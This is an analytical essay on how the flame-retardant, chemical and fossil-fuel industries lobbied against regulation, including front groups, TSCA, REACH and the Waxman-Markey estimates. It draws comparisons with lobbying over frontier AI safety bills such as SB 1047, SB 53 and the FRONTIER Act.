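The tobacco industry is part of the reason American sofas came to contain flame retardants. Smoldering cigarettes were starting fatal house fires, and some lawmakers wanted to require cigarettes that were less likely to do so. The industry pushed for flame-retardant furniture instead, as Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012) showed from the tobacco archive in an investigation for the Chicago Tribune. Peter Sparber, a former vice president of the Tobacco Institute, helped organize a national association of state fire marshals in 1989 and encouraged it to seek federal rules for flame-retardant furniture. The marshals thought Sparber was volunteering, but he billed the institute $200 an hour for several years.

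Since 1975, California had required furniture foam to resist an open flame, and manufacturers met the rule by adding chemicals. Scientists later found these chemicals in household dust and breast milk. Animal studies linked some of them to cancer and impaired brain development, though the effects on people were less certain. The benefits were also in doubt. The scientist who led a government study that the industry often cited told the Tribune that the amounts used in household furniture do not work.

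In 2007, while California legislators considered a ban, the three largest flame-retardant manufacturers (Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL) set up Citizens for Fire Safety. It called itself a coalition of firefighters, doctors, teachers and activists, but its lobbying filings listed only the three companies as members. Its director, Grant Gillham, had advised tobacco executives. In the Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says*, Gillham says he was told to hide his connection to the industry and that the group spent $22 million in 2007 alone to defeat the ban.

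The group paid its best-known witness, the burn surgeon David Heimbach, $240,000 in 2010 and 2011. Heimbach told California senators that a seven-week-old baby had died after a candle set fire to a pillow without flame retardants. The Tribune found that no such baby or fire had existed.

Gross, in *Money to burn*, describes five California bills that failed during the campaign.

| Bill | What it would have done | How it failed |
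|---|---|---|
| AB 513 | Banned one common flame retardant | Lost in the full assembly |
| AB 706 | Banned all brominated and chlorinated flame retardants | Passed the assembly, lost in the full senate |
| SB 772 | Exempted some baby products from the flammability rule | Passed the senate, lost in an assembly committee |
| SB 1291 | Put flame retardants under a state chemical-safety program | Lost in the full senate by one vote |
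| SB 147 | Replaced the open-flame test with one that furniture could pass without chemicals | Blocked in a senate committee |

Gillham later told California senators that he had helped kill 58 of 60 similar bills around the country in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015). Most of them would probably have failed anyway. If 15% of state bills normally pass, about nine of the 60 would have become law without a campaign. Only two of them passed, which suggests that the campaign stopped about seven.

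The evidence from California is better. The Center for Public Integrity reports that AB 706 also lost by one vote, so even a small effect could have decided two of the five bills. Senator Lou Correa, who voted against three of them, told Gross that accounts of burned children were "very powerful", though he thought the science was inconclusive. Legislators rarely say that a campaign's main message influenced a vote. Gross counted $23.2 million in industry lobbying and donations over five years, but California's filings do not show how much went toward any one bill.

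### What changed after the group was exposed?

The Tribune published its investigation in May 2012. By the end of August, Citizens for Fire Safety had taken down its website, and the three companies said they would now lobby through the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, according to Wilce. The council had denied any affiliation with the group. Gillham said a council executive had interviewed him for the job, and produced emails and calendar entries showing regular contact. The council then acknowledged coordinating with the group but still denied supporting it.

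California changed its policy soon afterward. Governor Jerry Brown ordered a review of the flammability rule in 2012, and the next year the state adopted a smolder test much like the one in SB 147. From January 2015, furniture had to carry a label showing whether it contained flame retardants (Betts 2015, *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*). A 2018 law banned most uses of flame retardants in furniture, children's products and mattress foam from January 2020 (Bureau of Household Goods and Services, *AB 2998 FAQ*).

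Five failed bills were followed by three successful reforms, which suggests that the newspaper's reporting mattered. But *Pruning chemicals from the green building landscape* also credits studies of people's exposure to the chemicals, and AHFA's *Flame Retardants*, from a furniture trade association, mentions a 2013 television documentary. Brown also changed the test by regulation, so the industry could not block the change in a legislative committee. The reporting probably made the reforms happen sooner, but it is hard to say by how many years.

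The industry kept using misleading tactics. When New York considered a similar ban, the chemistry council's public relations firm placed articles in local news outlets without identifying lobbyists as their main authors. New York Focus' *Inside the chemical lobby's unusual campaign to protect the fire retardant business* found that a tenant organizer quoted in the articles had never given the quote to a journalist. New York still enacted the ban.

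No AI group is known to have done anything as dishonest as Heimbach's invention of dead children. Meta's funding of the American Edge Project is public knowledge, and nobody has proved who paid for the AI-written news site that contacted Encode. Some opponents of SB 1047 made false claims about jail, but anyone could check those by reading the bill, whereas disproving Heimbach's story took reporters with access to medical and fire records.

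### The Toxic Substances Control Act

States were fighting over flame retardants because federal law barely regulated them. Congress began debating the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1971. Both industry and environmental groups objected to early versions, and Congress passed it in 1976 only after several compromises, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*.

The resulting act suited manufacturers. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* (Krimsky, 2017) explains that about 62,000 existing chemicals could stay on the market without review. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that it posed an "unreasonable risk", that the benefits of a restriction outweighed its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would work. For a new chemical, a company only had to notify the EPA, which then had 90 days to object. Companies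 did not have to test a chemical first, and testing could give the agency evidence against them. In 2003 the EPA found that 85% of the notices contained no data on health effects.

By 2013, the EPA had used the act to restrict only five existing chemicals, and a court had overturned its asbestos ban. Industry lobbying helped produce this law, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other compromises needed to get any bill through Congress. Besides the act's wording, the causes of its failure included a lack of money and staff.

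TSCA let the EPA's rules override state ones, but the agency made so few rules under this weak federal law that states remained largely free to act. California, Maine and Washington restricted flame retardants, and manufacturers began to see the advantages of a stronger federal law that would limit the states. The chemistry council set up another front group in 2009, the Coalition for Chemical Safety, to suggest public support for its preferred reform, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *The truth will out*. In 2015 it backed a Senate bill that nearly every major environmental group opposed.

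Congress passed a revised version in 2016 with support from both parties. The Environmental Defense Fund's *TSCA* says some environmental groups had by then joined industry in supporting reform. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule or weigh costs when deciding whether a chemical is dangerous. It must also make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale. In return, states cannot restrict a chemical that the EPA has found safe. They also generally cannot add new restrictions while the EPA is studying a high-priority chemical, so a state may have to wait years for a federal decision.

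The EPA still evaluates chemicals slowly. *TSCA 2.0* reports that the agency must have at least 20 evaluations under way at a time, each taking up to three years. At the minimum pace, the agency would need about 450 years to evaluate the roughly 3,000 chemicals used in high volumes in the United States.

The FRONTIER Act offers a similar trade, and TSCA's history is a reason to look closely at what federal officials would have to prove before halting a model. If courts demanded as much proof of an imminent catastrophic risk as they did of the dangers of asbestos, officials might rarely be able to halt one, while the limits on states would apply from the start.

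### REACH

The European Union put the burden of proof on companies. Under REACH, its 2006 chemicals regulation, a company must register and supply safety data on most substances it makes or imports in quantities of at least a metric ton a year. *REACH hardly reaching into US chemicals regulation reform* sums up the principle as "no data, no market".

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, described the industry's response in *Bulldozing REACH* (2005) as Europe's largest lobbying campaign up to that time. The trade association CEFIC led the campaign, the German company BASF played a key role, and American manufacturers and the Bush administration supported it. A study for Germany's main industry federation predicted that, in the worst case, an early version of REACH would eliminate more than two million jobs in the country.

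Lawmakers then reduced the data required for substances made in small quantities and exempted most polymers. The final law was therefore milder than the one the German forecast described, which makes the forecast hard to test. But German unemployment fell in the decade after REACH took effect, so the forecast is a poor guide to how a disclosure law will affect an industry.

Lobbying narrowed the EU's REACH regulation but left its central principle in place. *Industrial chemical regulation in the European Union and the United States* finds that even the reformed US law, TSCA, is generally less strict than REACH, although REACH overrides more local rules. Frontier AI laws combine features of both. Like REACH, they require developers to produce the evidence, but they do not require proof that a model is safe before it is released.

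### The Global Climate Coalition

American companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory cuts in greenhouse gases. Its members included Exxon, Shell, BP, Ford and General Motors. It manufactured doubt, as the tobacco industry had, by telling the public that the role of greenhouse gases in warming was poorly understood. Yet in 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was well established.

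The coalition's main target was the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that required rich countries to limit their emissions. Five months before negotiators agreed on it, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the treaty, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. According to State Department notes for a meeting with the coalition that June, Bush rejected it partly because of the coalition's advice.

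Those notes are direct evidence of influence, although officials often flatter the people they are about to meet. Bush's decision changed little in practice, because ratification needed 67 votes in the Senate. The coalition may have helped create the Senate's opposition, but unions and coal-state senators had their own reasons to oppose the treaty.

BP left the coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, as companies began to find membership embarrassing. It closed in 2002, after the Bush administration had adopted much of what the coalition wanted.

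### Who lobbied on climate bills?

The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 was the closest Congress had come to limiting the country's greenhouse gas emissions. It would have cut them to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The government would have set a yearly limit and issued permits that companies could trade. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders abandoned the effort in July 2010.

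Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, measured climate lobbying by searching federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", which turned up 64,162 reports. Each report's spending can cover several subjects, so if 10% of a sector's reports mentioned climate, Brulle counted 10% of the sector's spending as climate lobbying. By this estimate, organizations spent more than $2 billion on climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil-fuel companies $370 million and the transportation sector $252 million.

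Spending on climate lobbying rose when a law looked likely to pass. It went from $92.5 million in 2005 and 2006 to $715.5 million in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House. In 2013 and 2014, members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills, but spending was only $228.9 million because few of the bills had any chance of passing. The number of bills would therefore be a poor predictor of AI lobbying too. A sudden rise in spending may mean that companies expect a law to pass.

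Business associations and the sectors that produce or use fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. Some utilities with many gas-fired plants supported the bill because it would have hurt their coal-burning rivals more, so this is not the ratio of opponents' spending to supporters'. Brulle did not try to measure the effect of the spending, and points out that the House passed the bill despite the imbalance.

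### How much did lobbying reduce Waxman-Markey's chances?

Economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode published an answer in Nature Climate Change in 2019. Companies' own statements were not reliable, so Meng and Rode used two markets to infer what each company stood to gain or lose.

The first was Intrade, a betting site where people could buy a contract that paid out if a national cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. If a contract paying $1 cost 40 cents, bettors put the chance at about 40%. The second was the stock market. Meng and Rode checked whether each company's shares rose or fell when the betting price changed, after allowing for general movements in share prices.

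Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its shares fall by an extra 0.2% whenever the bill's chance of passing rises by 10 percentage points. A rise from 0% to 100% would then imply a 2% fall, so the company stands to lose $200 million if the bill passes. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, and General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric among the expected winners.

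Meng and Rode then matched these stakes with lobbying reports and found that companies with more at stake tended to spend more. They estimated the influence of this spending with a game-theory model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit and keeps spending until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of expected benefit. If the imaginary company stops at $1 million, its last dollar must have cut the bill's chance of passing by about one in 200 million. They fitted the model to all the companies to estimate how effective lobbying was on each side.

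The two sides spent similar amounts, but the expected losers lobbied more effectively. Overall, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%, according to *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* (Fernandez, 2019). Earlier research had put the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the lobbying's expected cost to society was 13% of that, or about $60 billion.

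Even on this estimate, there is only roughly a one in five chance that lobbying killed the bill. If the bill's chance of passing was 42%, it would fail 58 times in 100. In 13 of those 58 cases, or about 22%, it would have passed without lobbying, assuming that lobbying never rescued a bill that would otherwise have failed. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* mentions other common explanations, including Senator Ted Kennedy's death, which cost Democrats their 60-seat majority, and Obama's decision to put health care first.

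The lobbying could still have been worth far more to companies than it cost. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014) estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by about $150 billion. Cutting its chance of passing by 13 percentage points would therefore have been worth about $20 billion to their shareholders, while both sides together spent a little over $700 million on lobbying. This comparison is rough because it combines two studies, but even a large error would not change the conclusion.

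### How reliable is the estimate?

Meng's 2014 paper reports that only 143 people traded the contract on the betting market, for a total of $190,000, and that one of them bought 38% of all the contracts sold. In a market this small, a rich opponent could easily have paid to make the bill look doomed. Meng tested for manipulation and found no sign of it, and the price moved as expected after major political news. The contract covered any national cap-and-trade law, not just Waxman-Markey, but that bill and its Senate versions were the only serious candidates.

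The lobbying data are uncertain too. Reports that mentioned the bill or related bills totaled $1.5 billion, but many also covered other subjects. The later figure of $700 million depends on how one divides the spending in those reports among subjects. It also omits much of company spending on advertising, campaign donations and think tanks.

The most important weakness is the model, which assumes that companies spend rationally and know roughly how effective their lobbying is. The 13-point effect depends on the losers having lobbied more effectively, but Meng's 2014 paper, which used similar data and a simpler method, found no statistically significant difference between winners and losers. That does not refute the later result, but it suggests that the answer is sensitive to the method. Meng and Rode also could not explain why the losers' lobbying was more effective. One plausible reason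 is that defending the status quo is generally easier.

Brulle cites interviews in which policymakers called the lobbying a major reason for Waxman-Markey's defeat. Together with the economists' estimate, these interviews make it likely that lobbying hurt the bill's chances. The 13-point figure is best treated as a rough estimate of how much.

### What would a similar study of an AI bill need?

A researcher would need an actively traded betting market on the bill, with a contract that specified which version counted. For example, a contract on whether New York would enact the RAISE Act would have paid out even though Governor Hochul replaced most of the text. It would also help if the bill's chances changed suddenly several times on days without other big news about technology companies.

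Share prices are a bigger problem because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares while California was debating SB 1047 and SB 53. Google and Meta did, but they are so large that a frontier safety law would hardly affect their value. If a law cost a $3 trillion company $500 million, its shares should fall by less than 0.02%, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily changes. The FRONTIER Act would be a better subject than SB 53, because the power to halt a model could cost a company far more.

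Companies would also have to disclose what lobbying reports leave out, such as their spending on each bill and their gifts to trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups. Without these disclosures, a study would miss much of the AI industry's campaign.

Even with all these data, researchers could estimate only the change in the bill's chances of passing. To estimate the social cost of that change, they would also need to know how much the law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. AI researchers have no figure for the harm from an unpublished safety plan comparable to the widely used estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

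### Washington's carbon fee

Fossil-fuel companies also appealed directly to voters. In November 2018, Washington State voted on Initiative 1631, which would have charged large polluters $15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide starting in 2020, with yearly increases. Opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million, roughly twice as much as supporters. BP alone gave about $13 million. The measure led 50% to 36% in an October poll but lost 57% to 43%.

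The timing suggests that the advertising worked, since campaigns can influence votes on ballot measures more easily than general elections for office. But Washington had rejected a carbon tax in 2016, by 59% to 41%, when opponents spent a small fraction as much. The two proposals differed, and some environmental groups had refused to support the first. Still, voters evidently did not need $31 million of advertising to reject a carbon price. The campaign may have turned a close contest into a clear defeat, or the early poll may have overstated support, as polls on ballot measures often do.

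BP said it supported carbon pricing but objected to the initiative's exemptions for some large polluters. In 2021 it backed a cap-and-trade law in the same state, which suggests it was at least partly sincere. As with OpenAI and California's AI bills, BP's general support for regulation did not reliably predict whether it would support a particular measure.

### Divided industries and delayed laws

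Splits within an industry can help a bill, but not every company that supports it necessarily wants it to become law. Brulle describes research by Grumbach on companies that belonged both to a coalition supporting climate legislation and to a coal group opposing it. Grumbach argues that these companies preferred no law but wanted influence over the text in case one passed. They stopped lobbying for climate legislation once the threat of a law was gone.

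AI developers can hedge in the same way by staying silent while their trade associations oppose a bill, as some did over SB 53. Anthropic looks less like the companies Grumbach describes, because it kept supporting safety laws after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Meng and Rode suggest using these divisions when designing a bill. Under cap and trade, legislators can give free permits to the companies most likely to lobby against the bill. Exemptions and longer deadlines can serve the same purpose in an AI bill, as SB 53's revenue threshold did for startups. But legislators might exempt a company that later builds a dangerous model.

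The argument about foreign competition also predates AI. In 1997, senators objected that Kyoto would restrict the United States but not China. The concern was partly reasonable, because a factory could move abroad to avoid a carbon limit and keep emitting the same gases. Moving helps an AI developer less, because it generally has to follow a state's law to offer its models there. The argument about AI is instead that regulation would slow developers down.

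Delay does lasting harm in all three industries. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and a treated sofa can stay in a living room for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so a postponement as long as the one in the EU's Digital Omnibus can cover several generations of models, and nobody can recall weights published in the meantime.

Fast-changing technology can also make a law obsolete. After California banned two flame retardants in 2003, manufacturers switched to others that scientists had not yet evaluated. Frontier AI laws avoid that problem by covering every new model above a threshold of 10^26 operations instead of naming particular models. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, the laws won't cover them until someone changes the threshold.
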